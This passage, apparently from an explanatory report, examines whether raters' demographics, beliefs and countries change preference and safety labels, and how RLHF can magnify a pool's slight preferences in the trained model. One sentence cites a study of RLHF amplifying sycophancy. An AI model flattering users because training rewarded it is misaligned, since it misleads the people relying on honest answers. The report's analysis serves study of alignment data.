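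Raters may also use AI to produce labels that a dataset describes as human. A senior GlobalLogic rater who worked on Google's models, quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because research took too long. A label made that way may repeat the judgment of the model being trained.

An AI judge stays the same from week to week but can change completely when the developer installs a new version. Every label then comes from a different rater at once, as in the vendor closures. With each batch, developers should record the judge's exact version, its instructions and who wrote its criteria, just as they would record who the human raters were.

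## Testing whether a rater's background changes the labels

Changing who labels a dataset changes the labels only if the groups would label the same outputs differently. Researchers have looked for such differences in ratings of chatbot conversations, social media posts and emails. Some report clear gaps by politics, race, age or country, while others find that knowing a rater's demographics barely helps predict their labels. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because groups can differ on average even when group membership is a poor predictor of how any one person labels.

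### Giving every group the same items

In a fair test, raters from every group label the same items, with the same instructions and over the same weeks. If group A instead saw mostly mild jokes and group B saw mostly threats, group B would give more "harmful" labels even if both groups had the same standards.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings this way. It had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 ratings per conversation, whereas most projects collect three to five. With five raters drawn at random, a group that makes up 10% of the pool would be missing from 59% of the items.

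The analysis needs a regression that splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + group difference + rater's own tendency + item's own level + leftover

For yes-or-no labels, the first four parts add up to the log odds of a "yes". The item term accounts for some items being worse than others, and the rater term accounts for some raters being stricter than others in the same group. Without a rater term, the regression treats 50 labels from one strict person like labels from 50 people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. If each rater supplies m labels, and a share ρ of the variation left after accounting for items comes from stable differences between raters, the true margin of error is about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the one the regression reports. With 50 labels per rater and a share of 10%, it is about 2.4 times as large.

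The group term detects only a constant shift. If group A prefers X 30 points more than group B on one pair and 30 points less on another, the average difference is zero. So the regression also needs terms that let the group difference vary by topic. The developer should choose the topics before looking at the labels.

A simpler check is to shuffle the group memberships among the raters a thousand times, keeping each person's labels together, and recalculate the gap between groups each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

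### How a real difference can explain so little

Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B prefer X, and the developer asks 1,000 people from each. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 4 points, so a 10-point gap would be clear. Yet group membership would explain only about 1% of the variation in individual choices, because the variance of a single choice is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and the difference between the groups accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of that.

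Knowing someone's group wouldn't help you guess their choice, either. Always guessing X is right 55% of the time. If you know the group, the best guess is right for 60% of A and 50% of B, which is still 55% overall.

| A prefers X | B prefers X | Variation explained by group | Correct guesses, group unknown | Correct guesses, group known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 40% | 9% | 55% | 65% |

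Even the 30-point gap in the running example, which is very large by the standards of real data, explains only 9%.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these shares in three datasets. No single demographic trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in ratings of the same item in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (a set of ratings from Americans) or 6.2% in D3CODE (a set from many countries). Even small shares can reflect substantial gaps between groups. With two equal groups, a gap of 13 points could produce the 1.7%, and a gap of 25 points could produce the 6.2%. If a pool moved from an even split to 80/20, a 13-point gap would shift the pooled preference by about 4 points. The direction can differ from item to item, so the shifts may partly cancel out over a dataset.

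Wang and colleagues also explain why demographic differences are easier to detect in group averages than in individual labels. They treat each judgment as the sum of the item's general level, a deviation typical of the rater's demographic profile, and a personal remainder. Averaging n raters from one group leaves the first two parts intact but cuts the variance of the remainder from σ² to σ²/n. When they prompted language models to predict ratings, adding demographics raised accuracy for individuals from 58.7% to 58.9% at best. The correlation between predicted and actual group averages rose from 0.27 to 0.30, still a small gain. The group averages matter more to a developer worried about a changing pool, since a reward model fits the pooled preference rather than any one person's choices.

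### Politics, race and age within the United States

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports some of the largest differences. In the study, 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk rated 15 posts: five that were anti-Black, five that used African American English, and five that contained swearwords but no slurs.

Conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal raters did (a correlation of −0.37) and the swearing more offensive (0.17). A pool that became more conservative would therefore label racist posts more leniently and vulgar ones more harshly. A single average over both kinds of post would hide much of this change.

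Race and gender mattered less than politics. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 from white raters. Political leaning explained about 14% of the variation in raters' average scores for these posts (the squared correlation), compared with about 2.5% for gender and 1% for race. These shares are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' figures, because averaging each rater's scores over five posts had already removed some of the noise.

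Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings better than any demographic trait did. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.51 with offensiveness ratings of the anti-Black posts, which accounts for 26% of the variation. But the scale and the ratings partly measure the same opinion, since someone who denies that racial inequality exists is likely to see less wrong with a post that makes light of it.

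The 15 posts were also clear examples that the researchers had picked by hand. In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 more varied posts, with six raters per post. Beliefs about race still predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts. Political leaning no longer had a significant effect on those ratings, though conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

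In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens studied less extreme material. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 labels from 1,484 people on Prolific, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. In two of its four tasks, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were and 506 rated how polite 3,718 work emails were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives differences in points on that scale, with the other traits held constant.

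| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 |
| Black raters, compared with Asian raters | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| White raters, compared with Asian raters | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hispanic raters, compared with Asian raters | −0.41 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Aged 60–64, compared with 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| College degree, compared with high school | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.15 |

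Some of these results are less certain than they look, because each person rated about 50 items but the regression has a term only for the item, not for the rater. If stable differences between raters made up just 7% of the leftover variation, the gap between Black and Asian raters in offensiveness would no longer be significant. The age gap in offensiveness would lose significance at 18%, and the college gap in politeness at 45%, so the education result is the most robust of the three. The other two are still the best available estimates for this sample, but a developer shouldn't rely on them without repeating the test.

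Pei and Jurgens also compared their raters' scores with the offensiveness scores that the Reddit comments already had. White raters' averages correlated with the existing scores at 0.66, while Black and Asian raters' averages correlated at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the existing scores mostly reflect white people's views. Sample size could explain nearly all of this gap. In a nationally representative sample, each comment gets about six ratings from white raters but only about one from a Black rater, and single ratings are much noisier than averages of six. Given how little the raters agreed overall (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement), noise alone would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.43.

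In another POPQUORN task, people answered reading questions that had correct answers. Those with graduate degrees scored about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had finished only high school. The groups differed in accuracy rather than opinion, so the remedy is to select raters who read carefully, not to balance the pool by education.

For chatbot safety, the evidence on single traits is weaker. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo and colleagues focus on how much raters within each group agreed with one another, rather than on how far the groups' averages differed. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) used a multilevel regression and found no clear difference by gender alone. It also found none by race alone, except for a leftover category of seven people. But combinations of traits did matter. Among white and South Asian raters, women reported more safety risks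 than men, while among other Asian raters they reported fewer. A developer who checked only the overall gap between men and women would miss this, because the opposite patterns offset each other. The drawback of testing combinations is that each contains fewer people.

Labels also differed by professional role. The 350 DICES conversations also have labels from experts who write safety guidelines and oversee evaluations. These experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the conversations, and in most of those cases the experts considered the conversation unsafe while the majority considered it safe. A developer who replaces ordinary raters with experts could therefore change the labels considerably, even if the two groups had the same demographics.

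### Comparing countries

Comparing countries is harder because few datasets record both raters' countries and their demographics. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight suitable safety datasets. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, authority and similar subjects. They ran regressions with separate terms for rater and item, and measured how much adding either demographics or cultural zone reduced the variation between raters.

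| What people rated | Raters | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive text (D3CODE) | 4,300 living in more than 10 countries | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Severity of harmful topics | 1,400 in 8 countries | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Stereotypes in AI images | 379 from more than 10 countries | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.4% |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 119 in the US and India | 7.4% | 7.6% |
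| Chatbot answers (PRISM) | 1,300 from more than 10 countries | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Toxic posts | 1,000 from 5 countries, including the US, UK and Singapore | 5.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |
| Safety of AI images | 636 living in the US and UK | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Hate speech | 505, nearly all from one cultural zone | 10.5% (not significant) | 1.7% (not significant) |

As one would expect, country mattered more than demographics when the raters came from many dissimilar places, and less when most of them lived in similar, wealthy, English-speaking ones. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though. D3CODE, for example, has no ethnicity data, which probably makes its demographic figure too low. Ethnicity and country also overlap, since raters in India are nearly all South Asian. Saakyan and colleagues therefore tested whether cultural zone added anything to a regression that already included demographics,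 and it did in six of the eight datasets.

All these reductions are modest. Even in DICES, where both sets of traits did comparatively well, more than 90% of the variation between raters remained after adding either set. Two raters from the same country and demographic group can still disagree a great deal.

For some items, the raters' countries could reverse the label. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasized survival or self-expression more. They called an item culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. One example was a post attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

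About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets. This is probably an upper estimate, because the method required only three ratings per quadrant and a probability above 50%. Two "unsafe" votes out of three could be enough if raters elsewhere clearly considered the item safe. With a threshold of 70%, the share fell to about 3%. That would still be 3,000 items in a dataset of 100,000, and a pool from a single region might include no one who would notice the problem.

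The PRISM dataset covers whole conversations rather than safety labels. Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 participants talk to chatbots based on 21 models and rate the answers from 1 to 100. The models' ranking depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 model fell seven among people from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among people from Africa.

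It is unclear how much of this comes from different tastes. People mostly rated answers to their own questions, and different groups asked about different things. Older people, for instance, discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and a model can be better at one subject than another. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation. They also compared people who had asked nearly identical questions. Religious and nonreligious people who asked whether God exists still preferred different answers, but there were too few such matches to measure a country's preferences. Samples of 100 people also gave unstable rankings among the top ten models, so some of the changes in ranking between regions could be chance.

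PRISM provides clearer evidence that the choice of raters affects other people. Kirk and colleagues simulated choosing the model that 100 Americans rated highest on average, then checked how satisfied everyone else would be with it. When all 100 were men, people who weren't men tended to be less satisfied than when a representative sample chose. When all 100 were white, nonwhite people were less satisfied than under a representative sample, but the population as a whole was at least as satisfied, so an overall satisfaction score would not have revealed the problem.

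### Weak and null results

A null result needs a margin of error too, just like a positive one. In POPQUORN, women rated comments 0.02 points less offensive than men, and the published margin rules out a gap of more than about 0.06 in that direction. If a fifth of the unexplained variation came from stable differences between raters, that limit would rise to about 0.15. Both limits are small on a five-point scale, so this is good evidence that men's and women's average ratings of these comments barely differed.

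Taubenfeld and colleagues gave 550 raters everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Raters from the US and England each chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest gap between sizable groups was 6 points, between people aged 18 to 34 (47%) and those aged 45 to 54 (41%). Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups but report no significance test.

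These rates are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so they rule out one group being much more inclined toward empathy overall, but the groups could still disagree about particular dilemmas. If group A favored the empathetic action 70% of the time in one dilemma and 40% in the next, and group B did the reverse, both would average 55%. Ten raters per dilemma are too few to tell whether this happened. Most of the raters were also American or English, so the result is weak evidence about countries with very different values.

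Other researchers have asked whether demographics help to predict individual labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their model had a separate component for each rater, trained on an average of 22 labels from that person. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. Accuracy did not significantly improve. For example, the score for women was 62.2 out of 100 without the gender component, 62.3 with it, and 62.4 when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

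The groups could still have had different averages. The model already used each person's labels on other comments, and those labels contain most of the information a group average could add. If someone has marked 15 of 20 comments as toxic, adding their age is unlikely to improve the next prediction much.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test by predicting the labels of people the model had never seen. They trained Meta's Llama 3 on 147,648 labels from 2,614 raters, including those in DICES and two of the POPQUORN tasks. For new raters, adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved its predictions.

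Demographics did seem to improve predictions for raters the model had seen before, but mainly for those with a unique combination of traits, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The description identified each of these raters individually, so the model was learning one person's habits. Replacing the description with an identification number improved predictions much more.

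Pei and Jurgens, who had reported the group differences in POPQUORN, also worked on this later project. The two results are compatible because, as shown earlier, a 10-point gap between groups can leave the best guess about each person unchanged.

### Do demographics stand in for experience?

Researchers disagree about what a group difference means. Aroyo and colleagues use demographics as "proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly." Someone who has often received racist abuse may recognize a veiled insult that others miss. A developer can't easily record all those experiences, but it can ask about race. On this view, removing group differences as if they were errors would discard knowledge needed to train the model.

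The objection is that this invites the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about individuals from the average of their group. Even if white raters are more likely on average to call African American English toxic, a particular white rater may not be. Orlikowski and colleagues give this example in their 2023 paper, but say they are not accusing earlier researchers of the mistake. The average difference between groups may also not appear in other studies. Sap and colleagues expected white raters to judge posts in African American English more harshly than Black raters did, but found no significant difference.

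Who is right depends on what the developer wants to do. The developer needs only the two group averages to estimate how a batch of labels would change if group A's share of raters rose from 50% to 80%, and doesn't have to assume anything about individual raters. It commits the fallacy if it hires one Muslim rater and treats that person's labels as the Muslim view, or if it has a model imitate "a Black woman aged 60" instead of asking people.

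Proxies can also fail when the pool changes. A group average describes the members who were in the pool at the time, and newcomers from the same group may judge differently, as the young women who joined Prolific in the TikTok surge may have. A measured gap between groups is most trustworthy when new raters join through the same channel as the old ones, so developers should measure it again when the channel changes.

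If raters' beliefs drive the labels, a developer could ask about those beliefs directly. Sap and colleagues' results support this, and their second study reduced each attitude scale to a single question. But raters may dislike telling an employer what they think about race or free speech, and some will give the answer they think will keep them in work. A reasonable compromise is to ask one or two questions closely tied to the task and protect the answers the same way as those from the demographic survey.

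### When to expect a difference

Background matters most when the content concerns the groups or beliefs that divide the raters. Raters' politics made a large difference to ratings of anti-Black posts. Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from using demographics for toxicity in general, but said they would expect more benefit for content about the groups in question. A developer who can afford only a few tests should therefore start with ratings of political, religious or sexual material. Differences between raters on factual tasks are more likely to reflect skill than background.

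The evidence also suggests which traits to prioritize. Beliefs and political leaning had stronger effects than race or gender in Sap and colleagues' first study, and country had a stronger effect than age and gender in the largest international dataset. Gender alone had little or no effect in POPQUORN, the dilemmas or the chatbot conversations. Yet the early developer surveys reported raters' gender but not their political leaning.

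Two groups of raters can't differ much on a question when nearly everyone agrees. If the groups are the same size and 98% of all raters prefer X, the gap between them can't exceed 4 percentage points. Pei and Jurgens expected background to matter most in borderline cases and deliberately chose more comments of middling offensiveness, so the gaps they found may be larger than those in an ordinary batch.

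But ambiguity alone doesn't produce group differences, because people can be just as divided within each group. Many of Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas split the raters, yet the groups had similar overall rates. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked separately at texts that divided raters. On these texts, a model given each rater's identity generally came closer to the actual spread of ratings than one given only their demographics. Much of the disagreement on hard cases therefore seems to be individual rather than demographic.

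### How many raters each group needs

To plan a test, a developer has to decide what size of gap would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of raters needed in each group is roughly:

raters per group = 15.7 × V / d²

V is the variance of raters' average labels within a group. If each person labels a single comparison, V is close to 0.25. Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference between 60% and 50%. V is then the average of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.245, so the developer needs 15.7 × 0.245 / 0.1², or about 385 raters from each group.

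If everyone labels the same 50 comparisons, this number is smaller, because V is then the variance between raters plus one fiftieth of the remaining variance. If raters' rates of choosing X have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as in the earlier example, V is about 0.04 + 0.20/50 = 0.044.

| True gap | Raters per group, one comparison | Raters per group, average over 50 comparisons |
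|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 40 | 8 |
| 10 points | 385 | 70 |
| 5 points | 1,551 | 277 |

The last column applies only to a gap that runs in the same direction across the comparisons. Beyond 50 labels per rater, further labels from the same people help very little, and the money is better spent on more raters. Even with 500 labels each, detecting a 5-point gap would still take about 254 raters per group, because V can't fall below the 0.04 that comes from differences between people.

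The same formula gives the smallest gap a study was likely to detect. The US part of DICES kept between 21 and 25 raters in each of its four main ethnic groups. With 22 raters per group and the same standard deviation, a gap between two groups had to be at least about 17 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study could easily have missed a smaller but still important gap.

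If some raters supply far more labels than others, the developer should use each group's effective number of raters instead of its headcount. Group B in the earlier pool had 50 members but an effective number of only 11, which is too few to detect even a 20-point gap reliably. A developer that tests 100 comparisons separately should also expect about five "significant" gaps even if the groups agree on all of them, so it should repeat any surprising result with new raters before changing whom it recruits.

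## Testing whether a change in labels reaches the model

A difference between groups of raters affects users only if it carries through to the trained model. Training can in theory amplify a pool's slight preference until the model follows it almost every time. But the labels are only one of many influences on a model, and experiments that varied who supplied them have found mostly small effects.

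### How training can magnify a small preference

During RLHF, the language model gains reward for answers that the reward model scores highly and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Suppose it can give only two answers, X and Y. Write q₀ for the probability of X before training, q for the probability afterward, and g for the reward gap in favor of X. The ideal policy is the q that maximizes:

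q × g − β × [q × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

The part before the minus sign is the average reward, counting Y's reward as zero. The bracket measures how far the model has moved, and equals zero when q = q₀. The penalty coefficient β sets the price of that distance. Raising q pays off until the extra reward no longer covers the extra penalty, and setting the derivative to zero finds that point:

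log odds of X after training = log odds of X before training + g / β

If X and Y start out equally likely, the log odds before training are zero, so the log odds after training are g / β. Direct preference optimization has the same ideal policy, and Meta used a coefficient of 0.1 when it applied that method to Llama 3. With that coefficient, the even pool's reward gap of 0.20 in the running example gives log odds of 2.0, and the model picks X 88% of the time. The 80/20 pool's gap of 0.58 raises that to 99.7%.

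| Penalty coefficient | Model picks X, even pool (55% prefer X) | Model picks X, 80/20 pool (64% prefer X) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 99.999% |

The model matches the pool only when the coefficient, β, is 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) expresses the same result by writing the ideal policy as the pool's preference raised to the power of 1/β. When β is 0.1, odds of 55 to 45 are raised to the tenth power and become about 7.4 to 1. For example, even if people hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the ideal policy would use the slightly more popular one nearly every time.

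As the model's use of X rises from 88% to 99.7%, Y falls from about one answer in 8 to one in 300. That is a large change in Y, even though X's rise in percentage points is not much bigger than the 9-point rise in the labels. The model's output changes most near the point where the pooled preference switches from Y to X, which in this example is a one-third share for group A. If A's share rises from 28% to 38%, the pooled preference for X rises by only 3 points, from 48% to 51%, but the model's use of X rises from 35% to 64%.

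### Why real training falls short of the formula

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the starting probabilities of two independently written answers usually differ by a large factor, especially when one is much longer. If X starts at 1%, the even pool raises it to only 7%, while the 80/20 pool raises it to 76%. If X starts at 99%, neither pool changes it much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the effect shrinks toward zero as the starting model approaches certainty. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero whatever the raters think of it.

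A real model can also give far more than two answers. If some raters like X because it is warm and others like Y because it is brief, the model can learn to write a warm, brief answer that neither group saw. The formula assumes that the reward model fits the labels perfectly, but real reward models often score pairs that raters disagree on much like pairs they agree on. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches the ideal policy, and later training on other data can strengthen or undo what the model learned.

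In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested how much training magnifies a preference held by most of the rater pool. They took answers from a public dataset, signed each one with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 raters who chose between the signed answers. Two thirds of the simulated raters leaned toward names associated with Black Americans, and the other third leaned the opposite way. On pairs that differed only in the name, the Black-associated name won 67% of the time. Two models, one 16 times the size of the other, used Black-associated names in about 52% of signatures before training and about 99% afterward, even though a third of the raters had leaned the other way.

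The effects were smaller with real people. In a dataset of about 31,000 judgments by 227 raters, longer answers beat shorter ones about 73% of the time, and answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points beat plain ones equally often. Training made the smaller model's answers 33% longer and the larger model's 22% longer. But the share of answers with formatting, adjusted for length, rose only from 58% to 62% in one model and from 56% to 57% in the other, which is within the noise. At a coefficient of 0.1, the formula predicted close to 100% for both.

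The contrast probably arises because formatted answers may also be clearer or more thorough, and a model can learn those qualities without learning to use bullet points. A signature has nothing to do with the rest of an answer, so the model could satisfy the simulated raters' taste only by changing the name. Most differences between groups of raters resemble the formatting case, because a preference about something like political tone comes mixed with preferences about content and length.

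The models did learn some of the formatting preference internally. The scores implicit in direct preference optimization predicted raters' choices about 7 points better on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that did not. A developer therefore has reason to check both reward scores and outputs, because reward scores may suggest a change that users never see, and outputs may not show a preference that stronger training could bring out.

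### Models trained on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published at the AAAI conference in 2026) is the most direct test of the effect of raters' backgrounds. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, for a total of 27,375 ratings. A chatbot without safety training wrote the 1,761 answers in response to prompts about gender. For some answers, the researchers had told the chatbot to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

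Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'.

Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results from 0 to 1.

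| Ratings used for training | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These are differences of 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, and all three were statistically significant. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the women's and men's models. The choice of rating scale also had a slightly larger effect than gender. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.044 more than yes-or-no ratings.

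The comparisons are also extreme, because each model learned from only one group's labels. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share of the labels, moving from an even pool to 80/20 would produce 30% of the full effect, or 1 to 1.5 points. Under the magnification formula, the effect may not be proportional, so the change could be larger.

Differences between rater groups on one quality had no detectable effect on the other. The models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those trained on men's, and the liberal and White models were no less toxic than their counterparts. The two qualities are still related, because training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness itself. Learning to be less toxic evidently made the models sound more considerate,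 regardless of who supplied the ratings.

The significance tests don't account for chance in which people were recruited as raters. Ali and colleagues pooled their results over seven models, which shows that the differences don't depend on a particular model, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. The study had 138 Black participants, who each rated five answers, so they gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Models trained on ratings from a different 138 Black participants might have turned out differently. Comparing models trained on two random halves of the same group would have shown how much difference to expect by chance.

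### Higher ratings, lower scores

Conservative and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that measure.

A likely explanation is that training doesn't depend on how generously a group rates. Direct preference optimization learns from pairs of answers, one rated higher than the other. If one group gives three answers 2, 3 and 4 points and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, both groups produce identical pairs. Only the order matters, so a group's average rating doesn't predict what its model will do. For the same reason, strictness alone wouldn't explain the toxicity result, even though that result fits the idea that stricter raters produce a less toxic model.

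Generous raters can still weaken the training data when their ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose a liberal rater gives three answers 2, 4 and 5 points on a five-point scale. A conservative rater who is one point more generous would give them 3, 5 and 5. The conservative's ratings no longer separate the two best answers, so the model learns less about the difference between a good answer and a very good one. If this happened often, the model trained on conservatives' ratings would score lower even though the two groups agreed about the quality of every answer.

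The groups may also define emotional awareness differently, and GPT-4o-mini may score it by a standard closer to that of the liberal and White participants. In that case, the differences in scores would reflect which group's standard is closer to the scorer's rather than which group's model is better. Ali and colleagues checked the scorer against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With so few answers, the true figure could be from about 75% to 95%. Random scoring errors would mostly make the models look more alike than they are, but a consistent bias toward a certain style could create a 5-point difference where the raters would see none.

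One remedy is to have people from both groups rate the finished models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If Black and White participants each found the model trained on their own group's ratings more emotionally aware, the models would have learned different things from the two groups. If both groups preferred the same model, a difference in the quality of the training data would be the better explanation.

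### What happens to disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested how to handle disagreement between raters, which occurred on about 85% of answers. They combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version.

| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
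| Pick one rating per answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it, like majority voting, reduces about three ratings per answer to one. The larger number of ratings could therefore explain only part of the advantage. Unlike majority voting, averaging takes into account how strongly the minority disagrees. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 and the average rounds to 2.

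Majority voting may look worse here than it would elsewhere. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. That would explain why the method barely beat picking one rating per answer. Majority voting would probably do less harm for a developer with ten yes-or-no labels per item. The poor result from keeping only unanimously rated answers is also hard to interpret, because that rule discards about 85% of the data.

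The result gives a developer worried about its rater pool a reason to store every individual rating, even if its current training method uses only a summary. The developer can't recover individual ratings from a majority verdict, and keeping them lets it change the method later.

### Does a group's model fit that group?

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on one group's labels usually doesn't predict that group better than other models do. It should do so if models absorb the views of the people who label their data.

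Lerner and colleagues showed people on Mechanical Turk and Prolific pairs of online comments, many of them toxic, that were nearly identical except for the group they mentioned, such as one religion in place of another. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers combined 1,000 people's answers with an older dataset and trained small text classifiers on the labels from each group of raters. The table shows how accurately these classifiers predicted labels that were not in their training data. Random guessing would score 50%.

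| Labels to predict | Classifier trained on the same group | Classifier trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White raters' | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-White raters' | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |
| Democrats' | 57.7% | 58.0% (Republicans) |
| Republicans' | 58.9% | 58.8% (Democrats) |

The classifier from the same group did better in only three of the eight rows, once by a tenth of a point. The data still contain some sign of group-specific learning. Some classifiers are better than others on everyone's labels, and some groups' labels are easier to predict, so a fairer test averages the same-group advantage over both groups in a comparison. For race, the same-group classifier did 8.4 points better on White raters' labels and 2.8 points worse on non-White raters' labels, an average advantage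 of 2.8 points. The average advantage is 0.9 points for age and slightly negative for gender and party. Only the result for race is clearly larger than the published margins of error, which cover different random splits of the data but not different samples of people.

Lerner and colleagues also compared the classifiers' accuracy on labels from all the raters. Accuracy differed significantly with the gender, race or age of the people who had labeled the training data. Changing the raters can therefore change how well a model performs without making it reflect the new raters' views.

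The study is weaker evidence about values than it first appears. Lerner and colleagues trained the classifiers on people's guesses about what the average American would say, because they lacked data on personal opinions. Two groups with different opinions could make the same guess. The classifiers were also barely better than chance for some groups, so they could reflect little of those groups' own views.

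Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar test on InstructGPT. They hired a second set of labelers who had contributed no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original labelers did. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time.

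This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the habits of 40 particular people. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of changing the pool's composition, because the new labelers came from the same vendors and Ouyang and colleagues did not select them to differ in nationality, politics or religion. An average over all kinds of prompts can also hide disagreement on a few. The 2.8-point drop could occur if the unfamiliar labelers differed by 30 points on about 9% of comparisons and not at all on the rest, and that 9% could be the comparisons about religion or politics.

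### The base model's influence

Some researchers argue that the pretrained base model shapes a model's values more than its raters do. In the magnification formula, the base model supplies the log odds before training and the raters supply the reward gap. The formula treats the two as separate, but a reward model is usually a language model adapted to give scores, so its own base model can also influence the gap.

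*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence. The study gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every word in the models' vocabularies. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, one gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the other to variations of "Freedom".

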